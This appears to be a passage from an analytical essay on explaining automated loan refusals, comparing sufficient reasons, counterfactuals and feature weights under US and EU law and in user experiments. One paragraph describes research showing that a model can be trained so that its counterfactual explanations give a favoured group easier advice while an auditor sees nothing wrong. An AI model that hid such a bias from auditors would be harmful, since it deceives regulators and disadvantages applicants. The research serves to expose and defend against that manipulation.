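| Job | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Repayment history | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The applicant falls furthest short on income by the first method and on repayment history by the second. Few people who apply to this lender have a high income, so a low one hardly stands out under the second method. A lender that uses the second method and gives only one reason would therefore cite the flawed history. That reason is not sufficient, because the lender approves residents with a high income, a permanent job and a flawed history. Correcting the history would not change the decision either, because the applicant would still have a low income.

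A regulator could object that this lender should have to disclose low income as a ground for automatic denial, since nobody with a low income can pass its test. But the same problem can arise when no single factor is decisive. Suppose a lender gives one point for each of 20 favorable facts and approves anyone with at least 15 points. An applicant with eight points is refused and receives four reasons. Those reasons do not guarantee refusal, because another person with the same four shortcomings could have 16 points and get the loan. Correcting all four would also leave the applicant with only 12 points. A sufficient reason for this refusal has to contain six shortcomings and a contrastive explanation seven, so a lender that follows the advice to stop at four can give neither.

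The second method in effect calculates feature weights. Suppose we replace the average points of all applicants with this applicant's points, one factor at a time. In a score that just adds up points, each replacement changes the total by the same amount in any order, so this amount is the factor's Shapley value. The factors with the largest shortfalls have the most negative weights. The earlier objection that weights describe the score and not the decision therefore applies to these lists too.

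### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB has twice issued guidance on how these rules apply to complex models. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed lenders whose models are too opaque for the lenders to tell why an applicant was rejected. The agency's position was that lenders have the same duty whatever technology they use. A lender may not use a complex model if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding its own system is no defense.

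According to a footnote, tools that explain a model after the fact only approximate it, and lenders must be able to check the approximation. If a lender copied misleading Shapley weights like those in Létoffé and colleagues' example into a notice, the notice could omit the factor that decided the case and list an irrelevant one.

The circular also listed the purposes that Congress and the courts have given for the notices. They are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, to let applicants correct decisions based on wrong information, and to help applicants learn how to improve their credit. A list of factors can alert someone to an error in their repayment history, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to improve their chances, because it doesn't have to include the new values or combinations that would bring approval.

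Circular 2023-03 dealt with the sample forms in Regulation B, which lenders can use as a checklist of reasons. The regulation's commentary on those forms already forbids lenders from ticking the closest listed reason if they used a different factor.

After the change of administration, the CFPB withdrew both circulars and 65 other guidance documents in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), published on May 12, 2025. Its acting director wrote that the agency would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but the agency will not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviews them.

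The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, says in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the notice contains no objection to the content of any of the documents. This is slightly too strong, since a footnote contains criticism of an advisory opinion about fees for account information, but there is no criticism of either circular in the notice.

The withdrawal therefore has little effect on what a lender must tell an applicant. The circulars were not binding, and the rules that Circular 2022-03 quoted remain in the Act, Regulation B and the commentary. A lender with an opaque model still has to give specific and accurate reasons. However, the CFPB announced in the same notice that it would limit its own enforcement to what statutes require, and pointed to the other federal and state authorities that share the work of enforcement.

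### What changed in Regulation B

The agency has since amended Regulation B itself, but not the section on adverse action notices. The CFPB proposed *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) in November 2025 and published the final rule on April 22, 2026. It was due to take effect 90 days later. The rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts credit programs for disadvantaged groups. It also removes liability for disparate impact, which arises when a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group without a legitimate justification. Lenders still may not deliberately use a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. KPMG's *CFPB final rules Regulation B Section 1071 and disparate impact liability* summarizes another 2026 rule, which concerns data on lending to small businesses.

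An applicant could hardly detect a disparate impact from an explanation of their own refusal. Darwiche and Hirth's test can show that a decision depended on a protected feature, but someone has to compare the lender's decisions across both groups to find out whether an income requirement excludes more women than men.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over all three changes on October 29, 2026. The NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent them. Rouzer (2026), who announced the case for the NCLC in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, does not mention the notices, so the duty to give principal reasons does not appear to be in dispute.

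Some states are adding their own duties. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to show customers all the data that an AI system used to deny them a loan or an account, and to let them correct mistakes. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state has also adopted rules covering financial services that include loan servicing and debt collection. Showing the data differs from giving either kind of explanation. The loan applicant would see all four values, including residence, but could not tell from them alone which were enough for refusal or which would have to change.

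### A refused phone contract in Austria

In the leading EU case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the proceedings as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision.

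Dun & Bradstreet told CK her score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. By that account, she had very good credit. The company argued that it could not tell her more without revealing a trade secret. An Austrian court found in 2019 that it had given her too little information, or at least had not properly justified withholding it. When the city of Vienna declined to enforce that ruling, CK went to another court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought she should receive:

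- the personal data used
- the mathematical formula
- the value given to her on each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

To let her check all this, the company would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year.

The Austrian court asked the EU's Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires. On February 27, 2025, the EU court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that CK had a right to an explanation of both how the system worked and its result in her case. It did not adopt the expert's list. The table separates what the court required from what it only suggested.

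| What a company might offer | The court's position |
|---|---|
| A concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | required |
| Enough information for the person to understand which of their data the system used | required |
| A complex formula or algorithm by itself | not enough |
| A detailed description of every step | not enough |
| The plea that the system is too complex to explain | no excuse |
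| How far a variation in the person's data would have led to a different result | a national court could accept this as sufficiently transparent and intelligible |

The last row comes closest to a counterfactual explanation. The judges wrote that, for profiling of the kind in CK's case, the Austrian court "could, inter alia" find such information sufficiently transparent and intelligible. They gave this as one possibility among others and left it out of their formal answer. The judgment therefore doesn't oblige a lender to give counterfactuals, though it gives lenders a good reason to consider them.

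It is also unclear whether a counterfactual would be enough by itself. If the lender tells the loan applicant that a high income and a clean history would have brought approval, the applicant does not learn that the lender also uses residence and job. If the lender adds the other counterfactual, a high income and a permanent job, the applicant learns that job matters but still not that residence does. Since the applicant must be able to understand which of their data the lender used, the safest course is to list all four features alongside any counterfactual.

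The phrase "a different result" leaves open whether the result is the score or the decision based on it. In CK's case, the agency produced a credit profile and the phone operator made the decision, and the judges use a credit profile as their example of a result. The applicant in the earlier points example had an income of £30,000 and scored 36. An income of £40,000 would have raised the score to 46, which is a different result in this sense, but the lender would still have refused because it required 51. A company that reports only changes in a score may therefore not tell the person what would change the decision.

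A sufficient reason might also meet the court's requirements, although the judges did not discuss one. They held that people need to be able to understand the reasons that led to a decision before they can contest it. "Your low income was enough for refusal" is concise and meets that need directly. But it would have to reflect the procedure the lender actually applied, as in the US, and the lender would again have to add which other data it used.

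CK was refused despite an apparently good score. The judges also ruled that if the Austrian court confirms that the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet described, the company must explain how it reached the real one. CK can check whether the underlying personal data are correct by using a separate right to see them.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. Trade secrets are less of a concern with a single counterfactual, which reveals little about a model, than with a complete reason or a long list of explanations, from which a competitor could reconstruct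 part of the lender's rule.

### The Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act

The EU adopted a more specific duty for lenders before the judgment in CK's case. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) replaces the earlier rules on consumer credit. EU countries had until November 20, 2025 to pass the necessary national laws and were to apply them from November 20, 2026.

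Under Article 18(8) of the directive, a consumer can demand human intervention when a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. In *Los derechos del consumidor*, Guillem Izquierdo sets out the three rights this gives the consumer: to get a clear and comprehensible explanation, to express their own point of view, and to ask for a review of the assessment and its outcome. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing.

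This duty is broader than the one in CK's case because it applies even when the processing is only part of the assessment. A lender may therefore owe an explanation even if its employees make the final decision. But the directive does not require the lender to state what was sufficient for the refusal or what would have reversed it. A lender could describe its logic in general terms, saying that it considers residence, income, job and history but not how these combined. National authorities and courts will decide whether that counts as "comprehensible".

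Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The person affected can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. "Main elements" resembles the "principal reasons" of US law, and a list of them need not be sufficient for the decision or show how to reverse it. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so many loan applicants will have to rely on the directive or the GDPR instead.

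The starting date of this right is uncertain. The AI Act originally set August 2, 2026 for most of its rules on high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes a package of amendments that came into force six days before that date and postponed many of these rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for systems that assess creditworthiness and specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III.

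Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2, 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* confirms that the delay does not affect every duty due on that date. But the EU did postpone the provision that classifies credit assessment systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that none of these systems count as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not cover them yet. An applicant could reply that the article refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk systems, which has included creditworthiness from the start.

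## The case for telling people what would reverse the decision

The case for counterfactual explanations is that one short statement can help a refused applicant understand the decision, contest it if it is wrong, and do better next time, which are the three purposes Wachter and colleagues set for it. For example, "With an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan" shows that income mattered, gives the applicant a figure to compare with the lender's records, and sets a target, while revealing little of the model.

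The argument looks strongest when compared with the main alternative, explaining how the model works. A large neural network can have more than ten million adjustable numbers, and people can keep about seven items in mind. Even if a lender managed to write a full account of such a model, most applicants couldn't use it. Counterfactuals are much easier to produce, so Wachter and colleagues want companies to give them to anyone who asks, including people whose applications succeeded and people whose cases an employee partly decided. They call this a minimal form of explanation and accept that it may not be enough for someone who needs to know how the whole system works.

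Celar and Byrne (2023) add a psychological argument in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*. They draw on a theory about what people picture when they hear an explanation. The causal explanation "I got high marks because I had extra time" at first brings to mind only what happened, while the counterfactual "If I had had extra time, I would have got high marks" brings to mind both what happened and the imagined alternative. On this theory, a counterfactual conveys more but takes more effort to process.

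### Experiments on applying again

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports that computer scientists have proposed more than 350 methods for generating counterfactuals. Nobody had tested whether counterfactuals are the best way to help people reapply, so Upadhyay and her colleagues ran three experiments, with 100, 100 and 102 people.

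Participants played career counselors for students a company had turned down for an internship. Each résumé showed zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a simple model added up the stars, weighting some skills more than others. Participants could recommend up to four courses over three semesters, and each course added one star. They had to get the student accepted as soon as possible, because the student was struggling to pay the rent. The model had no information about the timetable or the rent.

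Some explanations were counterfactuals, which showed star ratings that would have led to acceptance. Others were reason codes, a ranked list of the three most important skills, similar to the principal reasons in a US lender's notice. In some tasks, the timetable let the student finish the courses recommended by the counterfactual in two semesters. In others, those courses took three semesters, although a different plan would have worked in two. The table compares each alternative with reason codes.

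| Alternative to reason codes | Plans accepted (alternative / reason codes) | Semesters needed when the timetable conflicted with the advice | Participants who preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.90 / 2.47 | 74% |
| Bar chart of each skill's importance | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.62 / 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.95 / 2.36 | 75% |

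A single counterfactual did not measurably improve the chance of acceptance. It saved a little time (2.00 semesters against 2.08) when the timetable suited the advice. When it didn't, most participants followed the advice anyway, and their students were ready almost half a semester later. Participants given reason codes more often thought about the deadline and moved on to the next skill in the list.

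Giving participants two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate. When only one could be completed within two semesters, participants tended to choose it, and they finished sooner than with reason codes. When neither could, they usually still followed one, and some felt they had no choice.

Upadhyay and colleagues give most weight to the tasks in which the timetable conflicted with the advice, because no algorithm can know everything that matters in a person's life. That emphasis is reasonable, but the averages for semesters count only the plans that succeeded, and someone who badly needs an internship or a loan may prefer a better chance of approval later to a worse chance now. The reason codes also had advantages that a real notice may lack. They ranked the skills by the model's true weights, and more stars always helped, whereas a US lender need not say whether a factor counted for or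 against the applicant. The participants were also advising imaginary students rather than recovering from a refusal of their own.

The last column shows the risk of relying on what people say they like. Participants preferred the bar chart by a wide margin, but it led to slightly slower plans than the list.

### Experiments on understanding

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested understanding by asking 127 people to predict an app's decisions. The app used five facts, such as body weight and units of alcohol, to decide whether someone was over the legal limit for driving. One group read counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. Another group read that John was over the limit because he drank four units. A control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone predicted the decisions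 in 40 cases with this information and in 40 new cases without it.

The counterfactual group was right 64% of the time, the "because" group 61% and the control group 59%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant. But the counterfactual group was clearly more satisfied with its explanations than the "because" group, and trusted the app more. Warren and colleagues worry that explanations can make people feel better about a system without giving them any insight into it.

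This experiment doesn't compare counterfactuals with sufficient reasons. Four units of alcohol don't put everyone over the limit, so "because he drank four units" cites a true fact that doesn't guarantee he is over the limit. This explanation also contains less information than the counterfactual, which adds a second value.

Participants judged the effects of sex and of a full or empty stomach better than those of weight, units of alcohol and drinking time, and they improved with practice only on the first two. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of possible values matters more than whether a feature is numeric. A lender should therefore expect people to learn more from "a clean history" than from an income figure, although income is the standard example of a counterfactual explanation.

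Celar and Byrne used the same app and an unfamiliar one that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. In their first experiment, 177 people rated counterfactuals as more helpful than "because" statements but predicted the apps' decisions no better after reading counterfactuals. In the second, 173 other people had to decide whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Overall, those who had read counterfactuals more often made the same decision as the app.

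The advantage depended on the outcome, however. Counterfactuals led to better decisions when the right answer was "under the limit" or "safe", and "because" statements did when it was "over the limit" or "unsafe". Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation works best when it mentions the bad outcome, as "you would have been over the limit" does. If the same is true of loans, counterfactuals would teach more to approved applicants than to refused ones. That would support Wachter and colleagues' proposal to explain favorable decisions too, but weaken the case for counterfactuals after refusals, when applicants need them most. Deciding whether to drive is also quite different from planning how to get a loan.

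More recent experiments are no more encouraging about the usual kind of counterfactual. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared four groups of people who estimated house prices with the help of an AI. Compared with no explanation, neither single-value counterfactuals nor feature importance scores significantly improved people's understanding of the model, but counterfactuals that gave intervals did. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people assessed loan applications, and those who saw counterfactuals understood the explanations less well than those who saw feature-based ones. However, these participants were in the position of the lender's staff, not of applicants who had been refused.

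Together, these results support a modest version of the first premise. Counterfactuals can help people understand a system better than no explanation, but there is little sign that they help more than other short explanations.

### What the advice takes for granted

A counterfactual also has to work as advice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identify four assumptions behind the belief that it will:

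- A change in a feature corresponds to a clear action in the real world.
- The data on past applicants show how changes in different features compare.
- The features matter only to this decision, and not to the rest of the person's life.
- The model stays the same over time, responds to each feature in one direction, and has only two outcomes.

A person can raise their income by finding a new job, asking for a raise or working more hours, and these actions differ in how long they take and what else they change. The applicant with £30,000 and two years in the job needs 51 points from a lender that gives one point per £1,000 of income and three per year in the job. If their income rises by £2,000 a year in the same job, they gain five points a year and reach 51 after three years. They then earn £36,000, which is £9,000 less than the £45,000 in the counterfactual.

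The second assumption is about how hard it is to change each feature, which searches usually judge by how much the feature varies in the data. Barocas and colleagues point out that a year in a job might count the same as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, and that neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for a particular applicant. If a raise would take six months of grueling work, and six more months in the job would bring approval anyway, it is better to wait. Someone who needs the money now and could switch to a better-paid job tomorrow may prefer to increase their income.

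*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives the example of advising an applicant with a high school diploma to get a master's degree. This may be a small change by a distance metric, but few people could make it just to get a loan. The researchers ran a two-day study in which 41 people judged advice in realistic credit scenarios. They then proposed a model of how people choose that includes both whether the advice is acceptable and how far it is from the applicant's current situation.

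Advice can also conflict with a person's other goals. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who wants a new job for its health insurance and would be foolish to stay in the current one just to improve a credit application. But a higher income is useful for many reasons, so an applicant may sensibly pursue it even when an easier change would also improve the application.

People may also read more into the advice than it contains. A model may not always respond to a feature in one direction. For example, it might count two to four years in a job in an applicant's favor but five years against them, so an applicant who overshoots the target could end up worse off. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) considers a person who hears that their account balance was too low for a loan. They may assume that the advice will still hold if their other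 circumstances change, and that it also applies to people with a similar background, but neither has to be true of a complex model.

The assumption that a decision has only two outcomes fails whenever a lender sets an interest rate as well as deciding whether to lend. An applicant who learns that a higher income would bring approval may not realize that the loan would carry a high rate. Qualifying for a low rate might require a different change, such as paying off debt.

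A lender can fix some of these problems simply by giving ranges instead of single values, stating the interest rate, and listing what has to stay the same. Each addition makes the explanation longer, so counterfactuals are short partly because they leave these details out.

### When the lender changes its model

Following the advice takes time, and the lender may be using a new model by the time the borrower reapplies. Barocas and colleagues note that lenders routinely retrain credit models, for example after a recession. If many borrowers follow the explanations, that can also change the data and make retraining necessary.

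The closest counterfactual is especially fragile because it only just reaches the pass mark. If retraining is as likely to raise the pass mark as to lower it, the advice fails half the time, even when the pass mark changes only slightly. The applicant who reaches £45,000 with two years in the job has exactly 51 points and would be refused again if the pass mark rose to 52.

Research on robust recourse looks for advice that would work under a range of models. If the lender expects its pass mark to stay between 48 and 54, it can recommend an income of £48,000, which gives 54 points. This is £3,000 more than today's model requires, and the applicant will not have needed the extra income if the pass mark does not rise. *ElliCE* (2026) aims to provide provably robust recourse using Rashomon sets, which are sets of models that perform about equally well on the same data. This can protect an applicant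 if the lender replaces one such model with another. It offers less protection after a recession, when the data are different and the new model may lie outside the set.

Wachter and colleagues suggest two other solutions. A lender could keep using the old model for a person who has already received an explanation, or agree by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. Barocas and colleagues describe this as a demand that the law treat counterfactuals as promises, which is stronger than the original suggestion. Either solution moves the risk of a change from the applicant to the lender. Lenders would probably respond by setting short deadlines or asking for more than their current model requires.

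### Wrong data and unfair treatment

A counterfactual is most useful for contesting a decision when it mentions a feature that was recorded wrongly. Suppose an applicant earns £32,000, but the lender's records show £25,000. If the lender says that an income of £30,000 would have brought approval, the applicant can see that the records are wrong and that correcting them would reverse the decision. Wachter and colleagues point out that EU law lets people correct wrong data but, as they read it, doesn't oblige companies to say which data mattered. Without that information, someone might have to check tens of thousands of entries to find the error.

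Changing one feature while holding the others fixed is appropriate when the change corrects an error in the data, though it often makes for poor advice. Getting a raise may require changing jobs, but correcting a mistyped income changes nothing else. Wachter and colleagues give this as a reason for not using a causal model.

A counterfactual can also distract an applicant from an error in their record. Suppose a resident with a high income and no job applies to the original lender. The applicant has a clean credit history, but a credit bureau has confused them with someone else and reports a flawed history. The lender could truthfully say that a permanent job would have led to approval. The applicant might then spend months looking for one when a phone call to the bureau would have been enough.

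The lender could prevent this by listing every feature that, if changed alone, would have reversed the decision. If correcting one entry is enough for approval, the list will include that entry. If two entries both need correcting, the list can miss them.

People also have to recognize a wrong decision before they can contest it. Celar and Byrne ran two further experiments, with 184 and 186 people, in which the apps got every case wrong. Participants found the explanations less helpful for drinking and driving than for chemicals, presumably because they knew enough about alcohol to notice that something was wrong. Celar and Byrne mention finance as a field in which people may have few expectations about what the decision should be, so a loan applicant might well accept a plausible explanation of a mistaken refusal.

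Counterfactuals are even weaker evidence of unfair treatment. Suppose a lender requires an income of £30,000 from men and £35,000 from women. The lender truthfully tells a woman earning £30,000 that it would have approved her application if she earned £5,000 more. Recourse methods are designed to find this kind of advice, so they leave out features that people cannot change. They therefore discard the counterfactual that would reveal the discrimination, which is that the lender would have approved the same application from a man. Barocas and colleagues warn that such explanations could even persuade people that the outcome was within their control when it depended largely on race.

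The lender could check protected features separately and report any that would have changed the result. But applicants would have to trust it to do so, and the check would miss discrimination that works through other features. Wachter and colleagues concede that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for racial bias. They suggest giving outside auditors access to counterfactuals, including those from the model in use at the time of the decision.

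### The lender's choice of counterfactual

When a refusal has several true counterfactuals, the lender decides which to mention. If the original lender charged more interest to people with flawed credit histories, it would earn more by advising the loan applicant to get a high income and a permanent job than by advising them to get a high income and a clean history. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar temptation in choosing which interest rate to explain. The lender could let the applicant pick the rate, choose one it thinks suitable, or choose the most profitable one.

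A developer can also build the bias into the model. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models to exploit the fact that a tiny change in the starting data can lead common search methods to a very different answer. For the original data, the searches suggested changes that were about equally demanding for different groups, so an auditor would have seen nothing wrong. When the researchers made a small, planned change to one group's data, the same searches found much easier changes for its members. A dishonest lender could use this to give a favored group better advice.

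The attack depends on searches that can miss the smallest change. It would fail against a solver that proves no smaller change exists, but such exact methods work only on fairly small models. They also don't stop a lender from choosing among equally small changes.

Barocas and colleagues propose that lenders should at least have to disclose how they generate explanations. They also consider a legal duty to act in the applicant's best interests, as lawyers must for their clients. Even a well-meaning lender would struggle to fulfill this duty. To choose the most useful counterfactual, it would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, and collecting this information would invade the applicant's privacy. They call this the autonomy paradox, since the explanation is supposed to give people more control over their lives.

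Applicants can avoid some of this by stating their limits, such as being unable to move or work more hours. They don't have to give reasons. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) cites research in which people benefited more from ruling out changes or setting acceptable ranges than from ranking features by priority, which they found more demanding.

### Gaming and secrecy

Lenders often object that applicants will use explanations to game the model, getting a better decision without becoming a better risk. An applicant who hears that their account balance was too low might borrow from a friend for a week. The balance rises, but the applicant is no more able to repay the loan.

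Barocas and colleagues treat gaming as another case in which a change in a feature does not correspond to the expected action. The lender assumes that people will raise their balance by saving, but the model treats a higher balance the same however it was raised. On this view, the fault is that the model relies on something people can change without changing how likely they are to repay. A lender could instead use the average balance over a year, which is harder to fake. Secrecy hides the weakness without removing it and keeps useful advice from applicants who would have saved honestly.

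Wachter and colleagues reply that counterfactuals reveal too little to make gaming easy, provided there is a reasonable limit on how many a company must give. That limit matters because a few counterfactuals can reveal a simple rule. The lender with the points system could tell its applicant that either £45,000 with two years in the job or £30,000 with seven would be enough for approval. Anyone who knows that the lender adds up points for these two features can then work out the entire rule. An extra £15,000 makes up for five years, so each year is worth £3,000. A points system with ten features would take ten suitable counterfactuals, and ten applicants could pool one each. More complicated models take more, but a lender sends out thousands of explanations, and the claim that counterfactuals reveal little is only about single ones.

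Two of the argument's premises therefore conflict, because offering several counterfactuals or letting applicants try out changes for themselves would remedy bad advice but also reveal more of the model. Some companies accept part of this risk. Credit Karma, for example, offers a simulator that shows people how certain changes might affect their credit score. A lender that gives each applicant only one counterfactual protects its model better, but in Upadhyay and colleagues' experiments it took two counterfactuals to produce more successful applications than a plain list of reasons did.

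## The case for telling people what was enough

If the lender tells the loan applicant that low income was enough for refusal, it makes a claim about everyone who applies. The claim is true only if the lender would refuse all 12 possible applicants with low incomes, so one approved low earner would prove it false. The applicant, a journalist or a regulator could look for such a person without seeing the model. Darwiche and Hirth prove that applicants who share a sufficient reason must get the same decision, so outsiders can hold the lender to the reason it gave. This is the first argument for giving people sufficient reasons in high-stakes decisions.

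A counterfactual explanation that describes a single point commits the lender to much less. "With a high income and a clean history, you would have got the loan" applies only to a resident with no job, because the applicant's other values stay the same. The lender could refuse a resident with a high income, a clean history and a permanent job without contradicting this explanation.

Counterfactuals can carry guarantees too. A conjunctive counterfactual can guarantee that any resident with a high income and a clean history gets the loan, and one refused person who fits that description would refute it. Many applicants would prefer this guarantee, but someone who suspects that the lender overlooks low incomes when it likes the applicant needs a claim about refusals instead.

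A lender can weaken its commitment by adding facts. "Low income and no job" covers only four possible applicants, compared with 12 for "low income" alone, so the lender could approve a favored low earner who has a job. If low income is enough, subset-minimality rules out the extra fact, but outsiders would have to run the model to show that it is unnecessary. Some reasons given in good faith are almost as hard to test. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man to whom a model gave a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000. The anchor for this prediction had nine conditions, including his race, sex, age group and blue-collar job, though there were only 12 features. Few people meet all nine conditions, so few decisions could contradict the anchor.

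### Judging the grounds for a refusal

A second argument is that a court needs to know the grounds for a loan refusal to decide whether it was justified. If the lender says that low income was enough, the court can examine whether the applicant's income really was low and whether a lender may refuse people for that. An explanation of what would have led to approval doesn't show which of the applicant's shortcomings was disqualifying by itself. The EU's Court of Justice likewise held that people must be able to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it.

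*Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) makes a related argument for if-then rules. From "if the income is low, the lender refuses" and "this income is low", anyone can infer the refusal by elementary logic. Charts of feature weights don't allow such an inference. In one study it cites, when a chart seemed intuitive, people took it as support for the prediction, and when it didn't, they took it as a sign that the model should be less confident.

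However, a sufficient reason may not be the lender's actual reason. The bank that rejected Alice for being a woman never checked her credit, yet her bad credit was sufficient for rejection. If she sued, the bank could truthfully cite her credit as a sufficient reason. Giving the complete reason would prevent this, because it includes her sex. The US rule that lenders must report the factors they actually considered would also prevent it. A sufficient reason is therefore good evidence that a refusal was defensible, but it shows that the lender acted properly only when combined with one of these additions.

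A single sufficient reason is also a poor guide to winning an appeal. Suppose the lender cites only low income, and the applicant proves that their income is actually high. The refusal still stands, because having no job and a flawed history are also enough for a refusal. The contrastive explanation {income, history} would have shown which facts the applicant could disprove to reverse the decision.

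There is little evidence on which kind of explanation helps people judge a decision. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which studies explanations of software agents, cites an experiment by Omeiza and colleagues on autonomous vehicles. People who read contrastive explanations understood the vehicles about as well as people who read "why" explanations, but were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. This counts against the argument from justification, but it isn't decisive because a "why" explanation does not have to state a sufficient condition.

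### What a regulator could check

The third argument is that the complete set of sufficient reasons shows whether a decision depended on protected features, since a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason includes at least one of them. But for many real models a regulator could not read the whole set, because a single decision can have trillions of sufficient reasons.

Darwiche and Hirth avoid the list by computing the complete reason directly. Their method needs the classifier in the form of a logical circuit, in which each OR gate has one branch for when a yes-or-no feature is present and another for when it is absent. Suppose a lender approves women with high incomes and men with permanent jobs:

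> (female AND high income) OR (male AND permanent job)

To explain the approval of a woman who has both a high income and a permanent job, the method takes two steps:

1. Add a third branch to each OR gate, joining what the two branches require apart from the feature itself. Here the new branch is "high income AND permanent job", which leads to approval for either sex.
2. Delete every branch that requires something untrue of the applicant. Here this removes the branch for men.

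The result is the complete reason:

> (female AND high income) OR (high income AND permanent job)

The second part doesn't mention sex, so this approval is not biased, although the first part shows that the lender makes biased decisions about other people. Darwiche and Hirth point out that an earlier algorithm for listing sufficient reasons could miss the second part, which would lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that this woman's approval depended on her sex.

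Both steps take time proportional to the size of the circuit, however many sufficient reasons there are, so the test for bias is also fast. Getting the circuit is harder. Researchers can build one for some Bayesian networks and neural networks, but the circuit for a complex model may be far too large. The regulator would also need access to the model, which the notices sent to applicants do not provide.

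With that access, the regulator can test a single decision more simply by running the model on the applicant's data with every combination of protected values. If the protected features are sex, with two values, and ethnicity, with five, nine extra runs are enough. The regulator therefore doesn't need the complete set of reasons for this test.

A regulator who wants to rule out bias in all decisions could instead ask for what Bassan and colleagues call a global sufficient reason, a set of features whose values always determine the decision. Such a set often contains nearly every feature, so it describes the model poorly. But if a lender proves that its unprotected features form one, then no decision depends on a protected feature. The original lender could not prove this if residence were protected, because it treats residents and non-residents differently even when their other values match.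 The proof would not rule out discrimination through unprotected features closely linked to protected ones, and it may be infeasible for a large model.

### Explanations with proofs

Marques-Silva and colleagues argue that high-stakes decisions need explanations that are proved correct. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* warns that unsound explanations could have catastrophic consequences in settings such as credit and law enforcement. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) reports how often popular methods for explainable AI (XAI) fail a logical check. A logic-based program checked anchors for boosted trees, a type of tree ensemble. An anchor was incorrect if any instance with the same listed values would get a different decision, and redundant if it was correct but included unnecessary features.

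| Dataset | Incorrect | Redundant | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Adult (income) | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| Compas | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| German credit | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Marques-Silva reports similar results for LIME and SHAP when the features they select are treated as a sufficient set.

These figures are weaker evidence against anchors than they seem. The check counts an anchor as incorrect if it has a single exception, even one that could never occur, and Marques-Silva notes that results improve on average when the check accounts for constraints learned from data. Anchors are also designed for a precision of 95%, not certainty. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied anchors for boosted trees to people outside the training data, the anchors were right 99.3% of the time on lending data, 96.2% on income data and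 94.8% on recidivism data. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) found that anchors exceeded the 95% threshold.

Nearly all anchors can therefore have exceptions somewhere even when their predictions for real people are usually right. Such anchors may be good enough for an employee who wants a rough idea of how a model behaves, but not for a lender that tells applicants it refuses everyone like them.

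Feature weights can mislead even when the calculation is exact, as in Létoffé and colleagues' example. Marques-Silva describes another classifier in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value.

Reading the reason directly from a simple model isn't reliable either. In the loan example, the decision tree checks residence before it reaches "low income", so a notice that copied the path would list being a resident as a reason for refusal. In a tree that Marques-Silva analyzes, one path tests five features when two are enough. When a model applies the first matching rule in a list, that rule may not even guarantee the decision, because someone else who meets its conditions might also meet those of an earlier rule with the opposite result.

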